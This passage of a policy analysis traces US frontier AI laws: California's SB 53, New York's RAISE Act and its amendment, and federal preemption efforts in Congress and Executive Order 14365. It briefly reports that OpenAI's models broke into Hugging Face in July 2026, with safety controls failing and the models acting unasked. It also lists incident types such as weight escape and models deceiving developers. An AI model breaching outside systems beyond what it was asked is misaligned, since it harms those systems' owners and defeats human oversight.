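SB 53 allows developers to follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's, if the Office of Emergency Services designates one. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. Once a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, the state treats it as complying, but a violation of that standard also violates state law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

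This option covers only incident reporting. A federal rule on safety frameworks, however strict, would not excuse a company from publishing the framework California requires unless Congress preempted the state law or California's legislature amended it. The federal standard does not have to require reports to the state, so California accepted the risk that its officials would no longer hear about incidents directly from companies that switched to it.

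SB 53 also preempts local law, canceling any rule that a California city or county has adopted since January 1, 2025 specifically to regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, had spent June 2025 fighting a federal moratorium on state rules. Unlike the moratorium, California's ban covers one subject and came with state rules on that subject, which makes Encode's two positions easier to reconcile.

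### What the sponsors gave up

The bill that the Assembly committee approved in July by 10 votes to 0 was considerably stronger than the law signed in September. It would have required independent audits from 2030, applied its main duties to developers with more than $100 million in revenue, and allowed fines of up to $10 million. It would also have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Amendments printed by September 5 removed or weakened all of these provisions, and gave the Department of Technology the power to make recommendations in place of the attorney general's power to make regulations.

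The audits were probably the most serious loss. They were more than four years away, but they would have given the state a regular check on whether companies were following their frameworks. Newsom's experts had also stressed independent evaluation. The table shows how much the final law differs from the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
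| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Property damage that counts | At least $500 million | Over $1 billion |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Unreasonably risky models | No release | No ban |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
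| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent; only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation; no harm needed |

SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of compute, ten times SB 53's maximum. But SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because it lets the state fine a company for breaking its own published commitments even if nobody has been harmed.

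Some of what the table shows as lost has started to return. In September 2026 Newsom signed two AI auditing laws that set criteria for independent verification organizations and create a state registry of auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). They regulate auditors but do not restore the audits that SB 53 lost. That month Newsom also named experts to carry out an executive order whose aims include a "kill switch" for AI (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). By December he was planning another order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).

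### The companies and the trade groups

Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the last amendments. Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred federal rules but that "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington". The company argued in its letter to the Assembly committee that competition could push developers to cut back their voluntary safety and disclosure programs, and that a common legal duty would prevent this. It was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025).

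In August, OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* (OpenAI, 2025) recommended that California treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed either the European Union's code of practice for AI or an agreement to be tested by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI noted that it had already committed to both, so it would have counted as compliant from the start. The final law does not recognize the European code, and it accepts federal standards only for incident reporting.

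OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. By August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that this could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that would struggle to pay for the monitoring, though he also thought the safeguards might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

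Meta called the law "a positive step" after it passed, as quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Google did not publicly support the bill. Anthropic endorsed it, while TechNet, a trade group to which both Anthropic and Google belong, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) took the same position as TechNet.

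In a joint letter, the three groups complained that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also wanted the law to state that a developer was not responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified. They objected to the revenue threshold because a small company can build a dangerous model, and they quoted Newsom's experts, who had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

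They had a point, and the legislature partly conceded it by acknowledging in the bill's findings that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. But applying the full duties regardless of revenue would have burdened startups in the way technology lobbyists usually warn about. OpenAI, for one, had asked the state in its letter to spare smaller developers. Legislators chose to regulate the companies that could most easily afford it, and accepted that the law might miss a dangerous model built by a company with little revenue.

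The opposition was still milder than in 2024, and the bill's supporters included the state labor federation, the University of California and Common Sense Media as well as AI safety groups. The Assembly passed SB 53 on September 12 by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate accepted the amendments the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Assembly vote on SB 1047 had been 48 to 16. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reported that CCIA and the Chamber of Progress urged Newsom to veto the new bill as well.

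### Why Newsom signed

Newsom wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) that he signed the bill mainly because it built on the expert report he had commissioned after the 2024 veto and because the country had no comprehensive federal policy on AI. He presented the law as a blueprint for places beyond California. His experts welcomed it in measured terms, saying that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

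Newsom also had less reason to veto the new bill. It could not stop a company from releasing a model, Anthropic had endorsed it, and it was based on advice he had requested.

Newsom was willing to let SB 53 give way to strong federal rules, but not to weak ones or to none. He wrote that if the federal government adopted standards that matched or exceeded SB 53, further action would be needed to spare companies duplicate or conflicting rules. He encouraged the legislature to take that action while "maintaining the high bar established by SB 53".

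### Existing practice, written into law

Critics of SB 53 can quote its supporters to argue that it changes little. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalize what it and many other frontier companies already did. The sponsors said the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The law lets each company write and revise its own safety standards, so it gives little protection against a company that does not take the danger seriously.

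The legislature replied in the law's findings that voluntary reporting had been neither consistent nor sufficient. Before SB 53, a company that published a safety framework and then ignored it faced mainly embarrassment, but now the attorney general can sue it. A company also cannot quietly stop publishing under commercial pressure, which is the danger Anthropic had described in its letter.

Making companies' commitments enforceable also gives them some reason to write cautiously, because a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one. OpenAI has already answered the Midas Project's complaint by calling its own criteria ambiguous. If the state accepts such defenses, companies with vaguer frameworks will face less risk of penalties.

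Supporters also make a "trust but verify" argument for the law, saying that what companies disclose will help lawmakers write better rules later. That argument depends on the state receiving the important evidence, and the law's narrow definition of an incident has already kept the Hugging Face break-in out of the reporting system. Legislators will also see much of what the state does collect only in summary. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send them an anonymized yearly report on incidents, and the attorney general must send one on whistleblower complaints.

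## New York's RAISE Act, from passage in June 2025 to its amendment in 2026

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill, on June 12, 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The New York bill was stricter than California's, but its sponsors agreed to replace most of it with California's wording before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027.

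### The bill the legislature passed

Assemblymember Alex Bores of Manhattan and State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had more in common with the vetoed SB 1047 than with SB 53. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The bill applied to any company that had trained such a model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for frontier models. Revenue did not matter, so an investor-funded startup that met these thresholds would have had the same duties as Google.

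The bill also covered distillation, or using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if its computing power cost more than $5 million. According to Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the clause was meant to cover companies like China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models this way. It might not have covered them, because the bill's duties applied only to companies that had spent $100 million in total.

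Before deploying a frontier model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and publish it with redactions. The state attorney general and the homeland security division could request a much fuller copy. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill that passed required no audit, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lists a yearly outside audit.

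The most important clause forbade a developer to deploy a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. "Deploy" included a company's own use of a model for anything other than development and testing, so the ban could have applied to models that were never released to the public.

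Developers had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, the failure of an important safety control, and a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request. An event counted only if it provided "demonstrable evidence" that critical harm had become more likely, though nobody had to be hurt. The attorney general could seek court orders and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

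The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously, as Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, and the Assembly passed it the same day. Two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, were among its cosponsors. Encode sponsored the bill, and other AI safety groups, startups, venture capital firms and independent AI experts wrote in support. The San Francisco Public Press counted 73 letters in favor among the 79 that legislators received, and cited polls in which 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill. The letters are better evidence of who organized a letter campaign than of how strong the opposition was, since the bill's opponents put their effort into advertising and private lobbying.

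### Chapter amendments

A New York governor can ask the legislature to wait until later in the year to send over a bill it has passed, as MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* explains. The RAISE Act reached Hochul on December 9, almost six months after the vote, according to Plural Policy's legislative tracking page *S 6953*. She had until December 20 to sign or veto it.

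The governor cannot edit a bill like this one, but she can offer to sign it if legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill early the next year that amends it. New Yorkers call these changes chapter amendments, because each new law becomes a numbered chapter in that year's collection of laws. The two sides negotiate in private, and the governor usually describes the deal in a short memo when she signs. The promise is not legally binding, so if the legislature fails to pass the second bill, the first remains law as written.

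This procedure suits both sides when the changes are small, because the sponsors avoid a veto and the governor gets better wording. It also gives lobbyists who lost in the legislature another six months to persuade the governor.

### The campaign to change Hochul's mind

The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025. Google showed the group's advertisements against the RAISE Act more than six million times from late June, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Some of its Facebook advertisements included a form letter for readers to send to the governor. The group also texted New Yorkers to oppose the bill, and Gounardes mocked the messages for exaggerating the harm it would do.

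Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that NetChoice also lobbied Hochul, and that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their state lobbying on bills like this one. Leading the Future, the industry super PAC, began attacking Bores, who was running for Congress.

Hochul was also raising money for her 2026 reelection campaign, with help from both supporters and opponents of the bill. Bores co-hosted an event in October that brought in nearly $250,000. Hochul raised more in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, who heads the trade group Tech:NYC. Unnamed sources told The American Prospect that Hochul had let the bill wait to raise as much as possible from each side. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have no effect on the governor's decisions. Because the bill's supporters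 also gave generously, donations alone do not explain the changes she requested.

### The rewrite and the bargain

In December Hochul sent lawmakers a draft that replaced the whole bill with SB 53, nearly word for word. Lapowsky, Axios and City & State described the draft, and Bloomberg Government saw a copy. The draft removed the ban on risky models and the clause on distillation, based coverage on revenue, and capped every fine at $1 million. Hochul reportedly threatened a veto if the legislature refused, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

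The draft went further than New York's technology lobby had asked. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. This suggests that Hochul wanted to match California for its own sake, rather than simply to meet local industry demands. The draft may also reflect pressure from venture capitalists, which Gounardes said he felt strongly during the negotiations. President Trump signed his order against state AI laws on December 11, while the two sides were still far from agreement.

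Lawmakers then won back parts of their bill in negotiations, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). They recovered the 72-hour deadline, in place of California's 15 days, and a higher fine for repeat violations, and they obtained a new state office to oversee the law. They also reworded the duty to publish a safety framework, so that a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" catastrophic risks, where Hochul's draft had said "approaches". They did not recover the ban on deploying risky models or the threshold based on spending.

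In her signing memo, Hochul said that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and called the agreed changes "clarifications". The criticism was partly fair, since the bill required companies to take "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risk and left courts to decide what those words meant. But "clarifications" understated the changes, because the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), repealed the entire article and replaced it with one more than twice as long.

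Gounardes and Bores introduced the amending bill themselves in January 2026. The Senate passed it on January 28 by 58 votes to 1 and the Assembly on March 11, according to PRIA's *New York S 8828*. It reached Hochul on March 20, and she signed it on March 27. The original act was due to take effect on March 19, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted, so on paper the stricter original version was in force for eight days.

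| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in computing cost | No separate rule |
| Harm that counts | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
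| Unreasonably risky models | No deployment | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Theft of model weights | Report if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Report only if it causes death or injury |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | Attorney general may seek them | Not mentioned |
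| Agency in charge | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to write rules | None | The new office |
| Effective date | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 |

### An office that can write rules

New York put the new office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and already enforces cybersecurity rules for them. DIGIT receives the incident reports and the confidential summaries of risks from models that companies use internally. From 2028 it must publish a yearly report, which may recommend changes to the law.

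A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office. The statement must name the company's owners, down to those with a 5 percent stake if the company is privately held. The company must renew the statement every two years. A developer that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day. The companies also pay the office's costs, so the office depends less on the state budget than California's enforcers do.

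Two smaller changes give New York officials more information than California officials are sure to get. Both states let a company follow an approved federal standard for incident reports, but New York requires the company to send the state a copy of each report. New York companies also need the office's agreement to submit their internal-risk summaries less often than every three months, whereas California companies can choose any reasonable schedule. New York's act has no whistleblower protections like SB 53's, though the attorney general's office runs an online portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development.

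The power to write rules is the biggest departure from California, where only the legislature can change what companies must do. DIGIT can adopt regulations to carry out the act and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, including, as the act suggests, information about what happened after an incident. The wording may be broad enough for the office to ask about stolen model weights or near misses. A company could argue in court that the legislature defined a reportable incident narrowly and that an agency cannot widen the definition. The office also could not easily restore the ban on deploying risky models, because the amended act contains no such ban.

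In September 2026, Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is deputy director. The office opened registration on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James created a separate unit to sue companies that break the act or other AI laws, and she was still hiring for it (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

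### Gutted or harmonized

The San Francisco Public Press called the amendment a move to "gut and rewrite" the act. It found that the provisions taken from California's SB 53 matched the original text by about 95 percent, and argued that the new definition of an incident had turned an early warning system into paperwork filed after a disaster. One of Lapowsky's sources had seen little difference between Hochul's draft and a veto, because the companies already had to follow the same rules in California.

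The complaint about early warning is nearly right, because the amended act, like SB 53, requires a report before any harm occurs only in certain cases where a model deceives its developer. Gounardes's office said he wrote the original clause on stolen weights to close the gap in California's bill, and the amendment reopened it. The sponsors won back the 72-hour reporting deadline, but it is less useful than it sounds because companies must report far fewer events.

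In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Without the amendment, the original act would have been in force by then. If it applied to the models, it would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because controls had failed and the models had done something nobody asked for. The final act, which uses California's definition, would not have required a report.

Hochul defended the law as creating "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", as Andrews quoted her in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The claim has some merit, because New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company can therefore write one set of documents for both states, which addresses much of the complaint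 about inconsistent state rules, at least for frontier models. A White House official still criticized "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" in response to Spangler's questions about New York's law.

People who say the amendment gutted the bill also overlook what it added. It requires a report on each new model, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and registration, and it provides for an agency with its own staff. The bill that passed in June had none of these provisions. Having a second state that can sue is also useful in case California's attorney general is slow to act or its legislature weakens SB 53. New York could also send its confidential reports to other states through a system that financial regulators already use, as Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*.

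Still, those gains are mostly about information, and the sponsors gave up the attorney general's power under the original act to ask a court to keep a dangerous model off the market. The state would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, with few accepted tests to rely on, so it might seldom have won. But the possibility of such an order would have given companies a reason to be careful that a $1 million fine does not. The critics have the stronger argument on prevention. The agency may make up for some of the loss, depending on rules it has yet to write.

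Bores said the deal showed that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press in January that he would try to fix the incident definition later. At the end of October 2026, he and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stronger bill they call the RAISE Act 2.0. It would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, so a lack of revenue would no longer exempt them. State-licensed examiners would check their safety practices, and the attorney general could again seek court orders against dangerous models. DIGIT could also limit the computing power a company uses for training, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Encode supports the bill.

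## Preemption through the defense bill and by executive order, November and December 2025

In November 2025, while Governor Hochul was still weighing New York's RAISE Act, Republican leaders in Congress made a second attempt to override state AI laws. They had wanted another bill to carry the moratorium since the Senate struck it from the budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, in July. On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told Punchbowl News that they were considering the annual defense bill, the NDAA. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, reprinted the article in *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025).

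President Trump backed the plan the next evening, writing on social media, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). During the summer fight, Trump had made no direct public statement, and senators had only Cruz's word for his support, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Republican governors could oppose the moratorium during that fight while praising the president's plans for AI, but after his post, opposing it meant contradicting him openly.

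The new campaign also targeted the states with frontier AI laws more directly. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and Scalise led it, hoping to head off regulation in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025).

### What supporters offered

Republican leaders never published the text they wanted to add to the defense bill, and they may never have agreed on one. The proposals in circulation ranged from language mirroring California's new AI law, SB 53, to a limited form of preemption, according to Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025). Copying SB 53 would presumably have made its requirements national, perhaps while barring states from going further. But the proposal that leaders gave up in December would have overridden most state AI laws without any new federal rules,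 according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

Child safety was an obvious area for concession, because it had been one of Senator Blackburn's main concerns in June. Trump wrote that a single standard could protect children and prevent censorship. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the language should leave states "some role". Negotiators were reportedly discussing a narrower clause that might spare state laws on child safety and transparency. None of this reassured social conservatives. On December 2, The Daily Signal was still warning that the clause might make many state child-protection laws moot.

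Opponents of preemption also feared that its supporters would offer to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in return, a trade that mattered more to people worried about catastrophic risk. The bipartisan bill would protect employees of AI companies who report safety concerns, security flaws or violations. On December 2, ten organizations led by the National Whistleblower Center told congressional leaders that they strongly supported the bill but would oppose any such deal. Seven individuals also signed, including former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, as well as Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig, who had supported SB 1047.

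Their letter, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), objects to the trade because much of whistleblower law protects people who report violations, and preemption would leave employees with "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist". The signers added that 47 states protect employees from dismissal for reporting breaches of state public policy, and that canceling state AI laws would weaken this protection too.

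They also pointed out that SB 53 protects employees who warn of a catastrophic risk even when nobody has broken a law. This was their weakest argument. The federal act could offer the same protection, possibly to more people, since SB 53 covers only employees whose work involves such risks. But a whistleblower act could not replace a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident. The signers feared that in exchange for the act, Congress would displace state AI laws on every subject, rather than only state whistleblower rules, as it would have under one-for-one preemption.

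Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and LawAI did not sign this letter, though ARI campaigned publicly against preemption in the defense bill. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption "a massive blow" to state laws on children's online safety, workplace automation and privacy, as S&P Global (2025) reported. As in June, ARI argued mainly about what its allies stood to lose.

### Why the clause never reached a vote

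Many of the moratorium's earlier opponents opposed preemption again. More than 280 state lawmakers from both parties signed a letter against any federal ban on state AI laws, and 36 attorneys general made a similar appeal, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2025). Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina state representative, agreed that governments should not overregulate AI but said the federal government had no right to stop him from protecting his constituents.

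The California Attorney General (2025) wrote separately to congressional leaders on November 21. Five days later, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), House members opposed both a moratorium in the defense bill and a White House plan to act by executive order. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also spoke out, as did Mike Davis, the conservative lawyer who had helped turn Blackburn against the June deal.

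Republicans could not pass the defense bill in the Senate on their own. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the clause "a poison pill" and promised "we will block it", according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws*. The people responsible for the bill did not want to add anything that might lose it votes, and the leaders of the Armed Services committees in both chambers were wary of the clause from the start.

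A different proposal might have won some of the missing votes. Moderate Democrats and members of California's delegation had told Punchbowl that they were interested in a federal AI law that preempted state laws, but that they would not accept a blanket pause without a federal standard first. Several conservative Republicans took the same position. Congress had only a few weeks left to write such a standard, and negotiators had not even agreed on an outline.

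On December 2 Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that its supporters were looking elsewhere, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Congress released the bill's text on December 7 without a preemption clause, according to StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* (2025).

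Carson credited the coalition, saying that the industry had "activated a movement that clapped back", according to MLex's *US AI policy group celebrates state AI law preemption dropping from NDAA* (2025). The safety groups' influence is harder to trace here than in June, because LawAI had no published text to find flaws in and no senator publicly changed sides at the last moment. The coalition's opposition made the clause riskier for the defense bill, but the need for Democratic votes might have been enough by itself to stop the clause.

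### Executive Order 14365

A White House draft of an executive order against state AI laws leaked on November 19, and the administration delayed the order amid opposition in Congress, including from Republicans, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The day after the defense bill was released without preemption, Trump announced that he would sign an order that week, according to Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025). He signed it on December 11.

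*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) opens with three complaints about state laws: that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for startups; that some states make companies build ideological bias into their models; and that some regulate conduct outside their borders. Its policy statement is a single sentence about sustaining America's "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". The remaining sections assign tasks to federal officials.

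The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with this policy. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and say which ones the Task Force should look at. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models to alter their "truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The administration could try to put SB 53 and the RAISE Act in the disclosure category, since both make developers publish information about risk.

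The department also had 90 days to announce that states with listed laws could not receive "non-deployment" money from the BEAD broadband program, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Latham & Watkins explains that this is the money left in a state's allocation after it has met the program's requirements for building networks. Bullock cites an estimate of more than $21 billion, about half of the program's funding.

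The order required other agencies to review their discretionary grants but set no deadline. They were to decide whether they could require a state not to pass an AI law that conflicts with the policy, or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while it receives the money. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it in discretionary grants.

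The order also gave tasks to two independent regulators. Within 90 days of the Commerce list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services and broadcasting, had to start considering a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had 90 days from the signing to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

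Finally, Sacks and the president's science adviser had to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws in conflict with the policy. The draft could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on a state government's own purchase and use of AI, or on AI computing and data center infrastructure, except for general permitting reforms. The order allows further exemptions but does not name catastrophic risk as one.

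The Justice Department was the only agency to meet the order's March 11, 2026 deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### What changed after the leak

The final order assigns almost the same tasks as the November draft, which the post *Rumored Trump EO* reproduces in full. But the draft was more openly hostile to frontier safety laws and the people behind them.

| | Draft leaked on November 19 | Order signed on December 11 |
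|---|---|---|
| State laws it criticizes | California's SB 53 and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination | Colorado's law |
| Catastrophic risk | A "purely speculative suspicion" | Not mentioned |
| Laws the Task Force may challenge | State AI laws in general | State AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy |
| Commerce Department's list | Laws in conflict with the order's statement of purpose | "Onerous" laws in conflict with its policy; the list may also praise laws that promote innovation |
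| Review of discretionary grants | Each agency alone | Each agency in consultation with Sacks |
| Exemptions in the proposed federal bill | None | Child safety, data centers, state procurement and use |

The draft also blamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for inciting the state laws. Sacks had made nearly the same accusation against Anthropic in October. The White House has not explained why it removed the passage. Bullock points out that the administration had taken catastrophic risks seriously in its July AI Action Plan, so dismissing them would have been a sharp change of position.

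Bullock thought removing the reference to SB 53 made it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that the administration would target the law. The new limit on the Task Force also offers little protection, because a policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation is vague enough to be used against most laws the administration dislikes.

The child safety exemption applies only to the bill that Sacks was to draft, so the Task Force could still sue over a child safety law and agencies could still withhold money because of one. Some conservative commentators thought officials would leave such laws alone anyway. Bullock doubted that officials could do so consistently, because "child safety" is a loose category and states could rewrite many of the laws the White House most dislikes so that they fit it.

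### What the president can do without Congress

A president can direct lawsuits, agency reviews and the drafting of a bill, but none of these cancels a state law. The law firm Gibson Dunn advised clients in *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* that the agencies were unlikely to have a legal basis for broad preemption and that businesses should keep planning to comply with state laws.

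The Task Force started with a weak legal argument. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* noted that its commerce argument closely resembles one that Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. ARI called the argument "flimsy" and "cooked up by venture capitalists", according to *Trump tries to block state AI laws himself after Congress decided not to*. Even the Pike decision, the precedent that the argument's supporters prefer, offers limited help. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona requirement that cantaloupes grown in the state be packed there, and noted that it was not dealing with a safety law.

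Sacks suggested that the federal government could override state laws under its authority over interstate commerce. That authority belongs to Congress, so it supports a federal statute better than a presidential order. Few federal regulations dealt with AI, which weakened the argument that existing regulations preempt state laws. Companies could already have sued on that basis, but Bullock knew of none that had done so against the best-known state laws by December 2025.

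The FCC seemed to lack the power to do what the order contemplated, because Congress gave it authority over telecommunications rather than AI. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) thought AI would most naturally count as an "information service", which the agency lacks authority to regulate. Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, had called stretching communications law this far "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

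The FTC has authority over deceptive practices, but a policy statement generally cannot preempt state law. The legal theory behind the statement was also new. The administration objected that Colorado's law might force AI models to give false answers to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. But the law prohibits only differences that are already unlawful, so Bullock argued that it could require a false answer only if another valid law did. A company could also avoid deceiving customers by telling them how its system worked. Colorado was still a convenient target because its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, disliked the law so much that he had supported broad federal preemption to get rid of it.

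### Adding conditions to money already promised

The order's threat to withhold grants had the best chance of changing what states did. Unlike the last version of the summer moratorium, it applied to the non-deployment money of any state with a listed law, whether or not the state had agreed to anything.

Congress set a formula for dividing the BEAD money, and the Commerce Department told states their shares in June 2023. Nothing in the BEAD statute appears to let the department withhold that money over a policy unrelated to broadband. To connect AI rules to broadband, the order asserted that conflicting rules threaten broadband projects and the AI applications that depend on fast networks. Bullock found this hard to take seriously, since a law on AI companies' disclosures has little effect on laying cable.

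The closest precedent, the Rhode Island ruling on transportation grants, favors the states. The court found that the Department of Transportation had exceeded its authority under the laws that created the grants, acted arbitrarily, and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions.

States would find it harder to win the same case over BEAD. Congress exempted BEAD decisions from the statute that lets courts overturn arbitrary agency action. In suits brought under the BEAD law, courts can overturn a decision only for corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. A state could try to avoid these limits by arguing that the Commerce Department had acted outside the BEAD law altogether, but courts accept that argument only in narrow circumstances. The government could also argue that the states had no settled right to the money, because the department withdrew its approval of all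 non-deployment spending in June 2025.

Whether an agency can attach an AI condition to other grants depends on each program's statute. Some statutes may let an agency refuse money for almost any reason, while others require reasons closely related to the program's purpose. An agency that applied a single AI condition to every grant would probably lose many of the court challenges.

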